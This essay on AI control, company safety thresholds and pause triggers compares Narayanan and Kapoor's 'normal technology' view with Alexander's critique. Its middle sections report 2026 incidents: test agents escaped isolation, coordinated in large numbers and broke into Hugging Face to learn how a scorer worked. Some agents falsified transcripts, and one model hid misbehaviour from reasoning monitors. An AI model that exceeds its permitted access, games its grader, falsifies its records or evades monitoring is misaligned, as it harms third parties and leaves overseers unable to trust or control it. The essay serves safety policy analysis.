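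AI companies are also in a race, and *AI is not normal technology* argues that a company may tolerate errors to move faster. Even someone who cares about safety has a reason to hurry if they think the only protection is for a careful company to build superintelligence first. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such races are an old problem, which governments can address sector by sector. They allow exceptions for cases where adoption is so rapid that regulators act too late, or where a company is so large that its AI does catastrophic damage before the market punishes the company.

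Market pressure for oversight comes mostly from customers, so it is weaker for AI that companies have not released. A bank can cancel its contract after an AI agent loses its money, but an unreleased model has no customers who could do this. Accidents inside a laboratory can still delay a company's work, lead to lawsuits and damage its reputation. The company therefore still has some incentive to oversee the model, but it may feel that incentive only after something has gone wrong.

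### Oversight of a stronger system

Narayanan and Kapoor favor the many ways of controlling AI that fall between trusting a system's alignment enough to leave safety decisions to it and requiring a person to approve every action. They reject both extremes, and expect that a person who must approve everything would either do so without scrutiny or lose out to a faster, less safe competitor. Auditors can instead test a system before release and at intervals afterwards. Monitors can alert a person when a system behaves unexpectedly, and circuit breakers can stop it when it exceeds a set limit. Engineers can give each system access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, or have a simpler and more reliable AI watch it. In September 2025, they wrote that controlling AI without alignment is possible, doesn't seem particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthrough.

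Scott Alexander agrees in his AI Futures Project reply that these methods are valuable, but mainly while AI is close to human ability. He thinks they would buy time to find something better. To explain why they would eventually fail, he borrows a joke by James Mickens, in which a good password protects people against everyone except Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, which nothing can stop. Alexander adds that the CIA presumably has excellent computer security and still has to worry about Russian spies among its own staff. By this analogy, it is better to build an AI that doesn't want to attack than to rely on stopping one that does.

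Suppose an unwanted action has to get past three safeguards, each of which stops the same share of attempts.

| Share of attempts that each safeguard stops | Attempts that get past all three |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 70% | 27 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 125 in 1,000 |
| 20% | 512 in 1,000 |

As the adversary improves, the risk rises smoothly, with no critical point, so the table fits Kapoor and Narayanan's claim. But it also supports Alexander's argument, because a safeguard that stops 90% of attempts by today's system may stop a much smaller share by the next one. The calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently, and if one trick defeats all three, the second and third add no protection.

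Narayanan and Kapoor did not answer Alexander point by point, but their original essay contains an answer, which is that he should compare AI with people who use AI rather than with people working alone. Defenders would have strong AI too, and they can look inside the system they are defending against. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. This matters for control because a supervisor is a weak safeguard if the system can persuade them. *AI is not normal technology* cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, was more persuasive than people in most one-to-one debates. That is a warning sign, but it doesn't refute the prediction, because people give up nothing by changing their minds in a debate.

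The answer to Alexander also depends on timing. When a company first tests its strongest model, it has no stronger AI to monitor that model. An older model may still be good enough, since recognising a break-in is often easier than carrying one out, but only if someone has turned the monitoring on.

### Break-ins by AI agents in 2026

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". This is the easiest part of the safety argument to test. In July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

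The Hugging Face incident happened while OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse and left out the safeguards it uses in its products. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they compromised parts of the company's research systems, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. In updates to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used accounts at four other online services. OpenAI reported no effect on customer data or its products.

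In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, because many agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to pass anyway. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

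This motive is fairly mundane and resembles the literal-minded robot more than a plot against humanity. Unlike the paperclip robot, however, the agents did not fail early and harmlessly. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident. The agents also gained nothing, since many already had the answer OpenAI's scorer would have accepted.

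OpenAI had earlier warnings. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report on the company's technical findings, traces the behaviour back more than two months before the break-in. In late May, one OpenAI team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand its significance, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had failed to act on several warning signs. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm went off three days later, and the company connected the two events the next day.

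Most of this evidence comes from the company whose models were responsible. Wijk and colleagues had access to more than a thousand complete transcripts, but they spent only six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read most of the material. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the text. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, which may be the most uncomfortable detail for anyone who hopes to control AI by monitoring it.

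Other companies besides OpenAI have had such incidents. Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during tests that the company had set up incorrectly, some as early as April. Malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. The Decoder wrote that METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies and wanted independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings.

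OpenAI had another incident on 20 September, after tightening its controls. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused other work on its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed American government websites over the summer. The September breach was much smaller than the one in July, but it happened at an earlier stage, during training rather than testing.

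### Two readings of the incidents

If "deployed" means released to the public, the incidents show that Narayanan and Kapoor's sentence is false. An unreleased model harmed a company that had no part in the test and had not agreed to the risk. No customer had adopted the model, and no organisation had rearranged its work around it. If "deployed" also includes the developer's internal use, the sentence could still be true, but it is much less reassuring. A developer can use a model internally as soon as it works, so the slow spread of AI through the economy gives nobody extra time.

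Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that people had set up everything that made the break-in possible. OpenAI chose to test hacking, left its usual safeguards off and connected the test computers to a service with internet access. In later experiments, it found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make the models more than 100 times less likely to attack its systems. OpenAI had monitors in July but did not run them on this test. It says the version it was using by late August, improved with hindsight from the investigation, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Hugging Face's security team, working with AI, detected and stopped the intruders, which is the kind of outside defence Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. They would also regard Hugging Face's use of open models for part of the work as an argument for keeping such models available.

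This reading is largely right about the causes, but accepting it means giving up part of the original argument. People had chosen how much power the agents would have, and the agents acquired more, partly by finding security flaws that nobody had known about, which takes capability. Capability and power are still different, but here greater capability led to greater power without anyone's permission. Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that people control a system's surroundings holds only if people also know where those surroundings are weak.

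The incident also casts doubt on the view that control without alignment is fairly easy. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Some agents described the attack as outside their task but joined it anyway, while a few refused to take part. OpenAI has since required monitoring in more of its tests and is training models to stop when a task is impossible. So the company does not rely on control alone, although it has good reason to prefer the cheaper method.

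The difference between OpenAI's products and its internal tests fits the argument about incentives. The company had built safeguards that worked well in its products, but it had not applied them everywhere inside the laboratory. Part of the reason is innocent, since testing a model's maximum ability requires removing some of its restraints. But a monitor would not have spoiled the measurement, so the test's purpose can't explain why OpenAI ran it without one.

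Even good safeguards may not be enough when a company runs many agents at once. OpenAI launched tens of thousands in the July test. Suppose a company runs 20,000 agents and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to break out. It should expect about 20 attempts. If better safeguards make each attempt 100 times less likely, the expected number falls to 0.2, but the chance of at least one attempt is still 18%. Over ten tests of that size, the chance rises to 86%. These figures assume that the agents act independently, which the July agents did not, since they shared what they found.

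The break-in depended on specific abilities, such as finding security flaws and persisting for days, rather than on AGI. It happened about seven weeks before OpenAI announced an "AGI era", and the model responsible never went on sale. The AGI label would have come too late in this case, so Kapoor and Narayanan are right that it would have been a poor guide to the danger.

### Speculative risks

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They mean that the true risk may be zero, and that research could find out whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid's path was already determined, and better measurements settled whether it would hit. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with forecasts of nuclear war, which depend on events that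 have not happened yet, so more measurement now would not remove much of the uncertainty.

Alexander thinks this distinction doesn't hold up, because forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16%, and another quarter put it above 40%. He also recalls that in early March 2020 some commentators dismissed the worst forecasts for Covid-19 because they rested on unproven assumptions. In his view, people who are very uncertain about a danger shouldn't act as if they were certain of being safe. Narayanan and Kapoor's point is narrower, since they do favour preparation, but of a kind that helps against many different dangers.

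The 2026 incidents showed that AI agents can break out of a test, cooperate in large numbers and attack an outside company without anyone telling them to, which people could previously doubt. OpenAI calls the July incident a "warning shot" about loss of control. But Sienicki and Sienicki stress that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe is not evidence for the rest. An initial failure would still have to spread, overcome every attempt to stop it and leave people unable to recover. In July, people stopped the agents within days, and the damage was small.

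### Risks that wait for adoption and risks that do not

Slow diffusion is a good reason to expect some harms to arrive slowly, but not harms that a single system or user can cause.

| Harm | What has to happen first | Does slow diffusion delay it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mass job loss | Many employers reorganise their work | Yes |
| Dependence on AI that people can't easily reverse | Many institutions hand over decisions | Yes |
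| A serious accident in one hospital or power grid | One operator gives AI too much control | Only if that operator is slow |
| A large cyberattack | One user or one uncontrolled system reaches its targets | No |
| A biological weapon made with AI's help | One group obtains a model, materials and a laboratory | No |

Narayanan and Kapoor are most worried about harms that grow with adoption. Their list includes job losses in particular occupations, inequality, the erosion of trust, mass surveillance and the concentration of power. They compare these harms to the harsh working conditions and inequality of the Industrial Revolution. Their economic argument applies well to such harms, because if adoption takes decades, unions, courts and parliaments have that long to respond.

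Time helps only if people notice the problem and can still change course. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gradual loss of control, in which institutions delegate more and more to AI until people can no longer realistically take decisions back. Delegation alone is not enough to cause this, since a government can replace a bad supplier. But each step could look sensible, and no accident would alert people to the problem. Such a gradual loss of control also has no obvious milestone, so Kapoor and Narayanan's case against AGI as a milestone gives no reason to think the process harmless.

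Narayanan and Kapoor make a different argument about deliberate misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or for phishing, which tricks people into giving away passwords. They conclude that safeguards inside the model will either block legitimate uses or fail, and that the main defences have to be in email filters, browsers and staff training. For biological weapons, they recommend checks at the point where people buy the materials.

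According to *AI is not normal technology*, biology is the clearest route to a catastrophe, because AI would only have to make pathogens easier to design and build, without acting on its own or spreading widely. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is partly convincing, since a design is harmless until somebody obtains the materials and does the laboratory work, and those steps are slower and easier to monitor than a conversation with a chatbot. However, every supplier would need checks, because an attacker has to find only one without them. A state with its own laboratories could avoid the checks altogether.

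Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to help defenders. Google, for example, has added language models to the tools it uses to find flaws in open-source software, and it can fix the flaws before attackers use them. But defences spread with the same delays as any other use of AI. If AI made a kind of attack easy this year, and the best companies protected themselves within months but the average hospital took ten years, the hospital would be exposed for most of that decade. For harms that a single attacker can cause, the slow diffusion that Kapoor and Narayanan expect is therefore a reason to worry, unless defenders get the new tools well before attackers do.

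## General and specific milestones as triggers for action

A trigger is an observable event or measurement that, by prior agreement, sets off an action. A hospital that needs ten years to protect itself from AI-assisted attacks has to start long before the worst attacks arrive, and a parliament that needs several years to pass a law also has to start early, so someone has to choose their triggers in advance. In practice, Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that AGI is not a milestone means that AGI would be a bad trigger.

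In the AI Snake Oil essay, the marks of a real milestone are visible success and immediate impact, as with the atomic bomb. Visibility is just as useful in a trigger, but immediate impact is a defect, because it leaves nobody time to prepare. A good trigger passes four tests:

- People can observe it. Outsiders can tell within days or weeks whether it has happened.
- It leaves enough lead time, meaning the time a safeguard or policy needs between the decision to adopt it and its working.
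- It bears on the action. It gives people a reason to do this particular thing.
- Interested parties cannot easily claim or deny it.

An upstream river gauge that gives a town a day's warning of a flood meets all four criteria if the town needs only a few hours to close its floodgates. If the town still has to build the floodgates, the same gauge doesn't give enough lead time. Whether an event is a good trigger therefore depends on the action, as the following table shows for five candidates.

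| Possible trigger | Observable? | Enough lead time? | Relevant to the action? | Hard to claim or deny? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of AGI | The announcement is, AGI may not be | Unpredictable | Barely, since it names no danger | No, the company decides |
| Drop-in remote worker | Yes, once employers try it | Perhaps for labour policy, not for security | Yes, for jobs and taxes | Fairly, since employers can check |
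| Measured level of AI research automation | Mostly inside companies | Yes if the level is low, little if it is high | Yes, for oversight of AI companies | No, while companies measure themselves |
| Ability to carry out cyberattacks | Yes, with tests and experts | Weeks or months before release | Yes, it points to particular safeguards | Partly, since the wording leaves room |
| Share of work done with AI | Yes, through surveys | Yes for gradual harms, no for attacks | Yes, for jobs and institutions | Yes, if a statistical office collects it |

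A declaration of AGI is the worst trigger. In April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI replaced the best-known example, the AGI clause in their contract, with a fixed date. A date is known in advance and cannot be disputed, but it has no connection with what AI can do. That matters little when two companies are dividing up rights to technology, but it would matter a great deal in a safety rule.

The arrival of an AI that can serve as a drop-in remote worker would be a reasonable trigger for changes to unemployment insurance or taxation, because employers would soon find out whether it could do the job. It would be a poor trigger for security measures, because its developer would probably have used it internally for months before an ordinary office could use it. Adoption figures would also be a poor trigger for security measures, since one attacker with a new model would hardly change the results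 of a national survey.

### Thresholds in company policies

The leading AI companies mostly use specific triggers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI includes an area only if AI could plausibly cause severe harm there, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company must also be able to measure the capability, and the harm must be new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. These criteria probably exclude most of the harms that most worry Narayanan and Kapoor, such as rising inequality, because those harms build up slowly.

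OpenAI has a High and a Critical threshold in each area. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The last is its closest equivalent to OpenAI's thresholds for AI research. OpenAI's wording includes the term "zero-day exploit", which means an attack on a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.

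| Threshold | What the model can do | What the company requires |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | It "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" | High-standard security, safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Without human help, it develops "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-protected critical systems, or it plans and carries out new kinds of attack from only "a high level desired goal" | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards of a Critical standard, which must be in place during development |
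| OpenAI, self-improvement, High | It is like giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | High-standard security |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | It is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, "sustainably for several months" | The same halt as for Critical cybersecurity |
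| Anthropic, automated research | It could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at up to five times the cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, tougher internal attacks on its own safeguards, and risk reports with outside review |

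OpenAI calls the superhuman research agent a leading indicator and the faster generations a lagging one. The lagging indicator would come very late. In OpenAI's example, the interval between generations shrinks to four weeks, so if the "several months" this pace must last means three, about three generations of models would appear before the indicator was met. The High threshold is therefore more useful as a warning. OpenAI intends it as one, since it expects to need significant progress on safety and security by then to be ready for Critical.

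Anthropic accepts weaker proof and counts an expected doubling of progress, so it can act before the doubling happens. Its baseline is harder to establish, because Anthropic compares the pace of progress with what the pace would be without significant help from AI, and the last period without such help is further in the past every year. Anthropic also concedes that it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger milder versions of the same measures.

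Small differences in wording can decide whether a company has crossed a threshold. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that its threshold meant a doubling of the pace of progress in AI's overall capabilities, after readers pointed out that the earlier text could also mean a doubling of researchers' productivity. If a normal year multiplied the effective resources behind AI models by nine, a year at double speed would fit in two normal years of progress and multiply them by 81. Doubling researchers' productivity would not achieve that. Anthropic's employees had already reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, so under the other reading the company might have had to treat the threshold as crossed.

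OpenAI and Anthropic each decide for themselves whether their models have reached a threshold. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber capabilities but not for self-improvement, and argues that independent bodies should make these decisions. It also criticises OpenAI for never defining which safeguards would meet the Critical standard. Anthropic promises that at least one disinterested outside expert will review its risk reports at the automated research threshold. That would help, but a reviewer who sees only what the company provides has limited ability to contradict it.

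A trigger is also weaker if the company can change the action it sets off. Fortune (2025) reported that, under the revised framework, OpenAI might release even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching its next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The argument is plausible, but every company in a race could make it, so there is good reason for a government or an industry body to hold all of them to the same trigger.

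Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI is the closest of these to Kapoor and Narayanan's view. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets" and that have at least a moderate ability to pursue goals on their own and to deceive. Because the threshold depends on power as well as capability, a company could cross it by giving an existing model more permissions.

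### What set off the pauses of 2026

The best evidence on how such triggers work comes from OpenAI's decisions between July and November 2026. Some followed an incident and others a measurement.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July triggered the earliest pause. OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and approved each kind of work separately before it resumed. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and delayed its largest planned training run for longer. An incident is easy to observe and hard to deny, but a pause that it triggers comes too late for its victims and can only protect against later incidents.

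The thresholds had not prevented the break-in. OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.6, its newest released model, as High for cybersecurity, a level that calls for safeguards against misalignment in large-scale internal deployment. But the company's monitoring concentrated on internal use and on the largest training runs, which it considered most dangerous, and did not cover every test that gave a model tools. A company can therefore classify its models correctly and still fail to monitor the activity where harm starts.

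The incident also led to a dispute over whether OpenAI had already crossed the Critical threshold. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked if an escape followed by an attack on another company did not cross it. Fortune also quoted a more cautious view, that a model might first have to demonstrate a more severe attack, such as one that gave it control over a computer's operating system. The phrases "all severity levels" and "many hardened real-world critical systems" support the cautious view, but they also allow a company to say after almost any incident that its model has not yet shown enough capability to meet the threshold.

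OpenAI acted on much weaker evidence in August. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had critical cyber capabilities. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls. According to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI voluntarily informed the administration of the delay. Reversing the burden of proof removes much of the room for dispute, because a company that has to show its model is below a threshold gains nothing from vague wording.

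OpenAI then spent more than three weeks gathering evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was its first at the Critical level.

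Astra went on sale two days later, 27 days after the first warning. The framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development as well as at release, and OpenAI judged that the protections it had added in the meantime were enough to release Astra. It restricted the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It also encrypted stored copies of Astra and required the model to pass alignment tests before employees could use it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

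Four weeks is a short time to define and test safeguards against a danger that OpenAI describes as potentially catastrophic. OpenAI had released its first model at the High level in February, so it had about six months' warning that Critical might follow. It could have specified the safeguards at any time since the first version of the framework in December 2023. By waiting for the evidence, it used up lead time that the High threshold had provided.

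In September, an agent's escape from network restrictions during a training run led to another pause. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a different arrangement, in which a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before release. Models train without live internet access. The reviews are required however capable the model is, so OpenAI depends less on noticing exactly when a model crosses a capability threshold.

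None of these decisions depended on whether anybody thought AGI had arrived. A single company made all of them, and for several, only its own account of its reasons is available. They still count against the idea that AI companies need a general milestone before they will slow down.

### The case for a general milestone

Specific thresholds protect only against dangers that somebody has thought of and can measure. OpenAI's framework also lists dangers that the company studies but has not yet set thresholds for. One is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, "without being directed by a human", which fairly describes what the agents did to Hugging Face. OpenAI had foreseen this danger and was waiting for a better way to measure it.

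Astra is another example. In a simulated version of the July test, with the product safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But OpenAI found that Astra could control its written reasoning better than Sol and was less likely to reveal misbehaviour there, and monitors rely on that reasoning. A company that counted only attempted attacks would conclude that Astra was safer, although the method for catching its attempts had become less reliable. A general milestone could make a company or regulator look again at everything, including problems for which no one had set a threshold.

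Several specific thresholds may also be crossed together. Anthropic gives this as a reason for watching automated AI research, which could speed up progress until all the other dangers on its list, and more, "develop very quickly". A government with separate offices for biological weapons, cyberattacks and labour markets might cope if these problems came years apart. If they came within six months, it would need to have planned for all of them together, and no single office would have been responsible for starting that plan.

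The political argument is harder to test. Most voters and many legislators will not follow the difference between High and Critical cyber capabilities, but they can understand a warning that machines are about to match people. A date or event that everyone recognises may get a slow parliament to start work on a law. OpenAI itself has proposed a fairly general gate. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports the company's view that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely".

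Specific thresholds have nevertheless become part of law. According to GovAI, AI companies' safety frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Legislators therefore don't seem to need the term AGI. However, those laws mostly require companies to write down and follow their own policies, which is easier than agreeing on limits.

### The case against one

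People can wait indefinitely for a general milestone such as AGI, because each new system will fail at something and anyone who prefers to do nothing can point to the failure. They can also act too soon. If a company announces that it has reached the milestone, an employer might dismiss staff, or a government might take emergency powers, before anyone knows what the new system does. In the AI Snake Oil essay, Kapoor and Narayanan advise businesses to adopt AI products cautiously and to run careful experiments first, which applies equally before and after an AGI announcement.

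A single trigger is also badly timed for most of the actions that depend on it. Suppose one safeguard takes three weeks to set up, another takes three years, and both have to be ready when a certain danger appears. A milestone three weeks before the danger is far too late for the slow safeguard, while one three years before it is early enough for both but makes people pay for the quick safeguard for almost three years before they need it. Separate triggers, based on how long each measure takes to set up, avoid this.

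The best response to the arguments for a general milestone is to use it to start a review. A review takes little preparation, can address dangers that nobody listed, and does limited harm if the milestone turns out to be meaningless. Automated AI research is probably a better trigger than AGI, because it could bring the other thresholds closer together and researchers can at least define what they would measure. Kapoor and Narayanan already accept the need for early warning in that area.

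### Resilience and early warning

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly want to reduce the need for triggers. Their main policy is resilience, which AI as Normal Technology describes as a way for policymakers to adapt quickly to effects they could not foresee. They point out that AI's social effects have been much harder to predict than its capabilities. Many observers expected AI to manipulate elections, which has not happened on the scale they feared. Few foresaw that some users would develop delusions in long conversations with chatbots that agree with them. They consider Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about the years to 2026 eerily accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society, as he has acknowledged.

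This contrast weakens the case for any trigger based on forecasts of social effects. It also slightly supports the other side, because it suggests that capabilities, which companies use for their thresholds, are among the more predictable things to monitor.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right. They want governments to fund research on risks and to collect better evidence about how people use AI and how it fails. Better evidence helps people on both sides of the argument and makes governments less likely to act on a milestone that does not exist.

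Their third proposal is to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard into an early warning system for particular fields. They stress that it would show what agents can do now, not predict what comes next. On the four tests, it should do well on relevance, because each threshold belongs to one field, and it should be hard to manipulate, because independent researchers run the evaluations. Its lead time would be the gap between an agent's first success and widespread effects, and they expect that gap to be long. The system would be weakest on unreleased models, like the one behind the July break-in, because outsiders can test those only with the company's permission.

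Resilience measures are easy to postpone because they don't depend on reaching any milestone. Hospitals can improve their computer security now, but they can also keep putting it off, as American air traffic control has done with its modernisation. Measures that are worth taking in any case may still need a deadline, and a specific capability threshold can serve as one.

### What both sides accept

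In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published their joint statement with Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen in Asterisk. It grew out of a workshop that July, where the participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, wrote the first draft.

They agreed on several policies that do not depend on when, or whether, AGI arrives:

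- People should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and should not rely on alignment as the last or only defence.
- Current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making.
- Developers of the most advanced models should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test the models during training as well as at the end of it.
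- Whistleblowers and independent safety researchers need better legal protection.
- Governments should build up enough technical expertise to follow the industry and to coordinate defences.
- AI should generally spread through the economy, because people benefit from it and learn about its risks by using it.
- Governments should be on the lookout for rapid improvement of AI in secret.

A government could adopt almost all of these now, so the dispute about AGI matters less for policy than it seems to. Auditing during training is perhaps the most useful, because auditors would see a model while it was still inside the company. Watching for secret progress, however, requires a trigger based on figures that only companies have. The statement calls for information on capabilities, safety incidents and methods of control to reach the public quickly.

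The two sides also agreed that ordinary benchmark scores would not settle their argument. Both thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks, even those with AGI in the name. Narayanan and Kapoor said this would not mean that AI could replace people at the underlying work, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. A high score on a general benchmark would therefore be a poor trigger for action for both sides.

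Their remaining disagreement on safety is about timing. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think that methods of control other than alignment will work for weaker systems but fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. If they are right, a policy that works today without a trigger will later need one to show when those methods are no longer good enough. Regular attempts to defeat the controls would provide that trigger. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its own training systems, and a successful breakout would be a far more useful signal than an announcement of AGI.

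### False alarms and missed ones

A trigger that is easier to set off pauses more safe models but misses fewer dangerous ones. Suppose companies build 100 models, two of them dangerous. The table compares two triggers, counting each pause as a loss of 1.

| Trigger | Dangerous models caught | Safe models paused | Total if a miss costs 10 | Total if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 2 of 2 | 20 | 22 | 22 |
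| Strict | 1 of 2 | 2 | 13 | 103 |

The strict trigger avoids 19 pauses that the sensitive trigger would cause but misses one danger, so it is better only if the miss does less harm than the 19 pauses. More than nine in ten of the sensitive trigger's alarms are false, which would look bad in the press, but it is still the right choice if the danger is large.

OpenAI's figures give a rough idea of the real ratio between the cost of a pause and the harm it might prevent. Its revenue was running at about $40 billion a year in August 2026, so two weeks of revenue would be about $1.5 billion. The two-week pause cost far less than that in lost sales, because customers kept paying for existing models. Severe harm in OpenAI's sense starts at perhaps $200 billion. Even if the pause had cost $1.5 billion, it would have been worth it if it removed a 0.8% chance of such harm. This helps explain why "cannot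 rule out" can be a sensible standard for a temporary pause.

Several things raise that figure. If rivals carried on, as Anthropic's argument about racing suggests they might, and the pause prevented the harm only one time in four, the break-even chance would rise to about 3%. Delay also harms people who would have used the model to find and fix security flaws. Safeguards are a continuing burden too. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it monitors, and warns that its safety checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Repeated false alarms may also lead people to ignore later ones.

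The harm from a false alarm depends most on whether people can undo their response. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, and a company can withdraw a restriction within a day. An agency that has dismissed its experts because it expects AGI cannot easily get them back, and governments often keep emergency powers longer than the emergency lasts. Weak evidence is therefore enough to justify a short pause or an extra audit, but permanent changes need much stronger evidence.

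Who sets the trigger also matters. A company bears most of the cost of its own pause but only part of the harm its model does to others. If OpenAI expected to pay for a tenth of a $200 billion disaster, pausing would be worth the cost to the company only if the chance of disaster were above about 8%, ten times the threshold for society. Even an honest company would then wait too long, unless the law made it pay for the damage or someone else decided when it had to stop.
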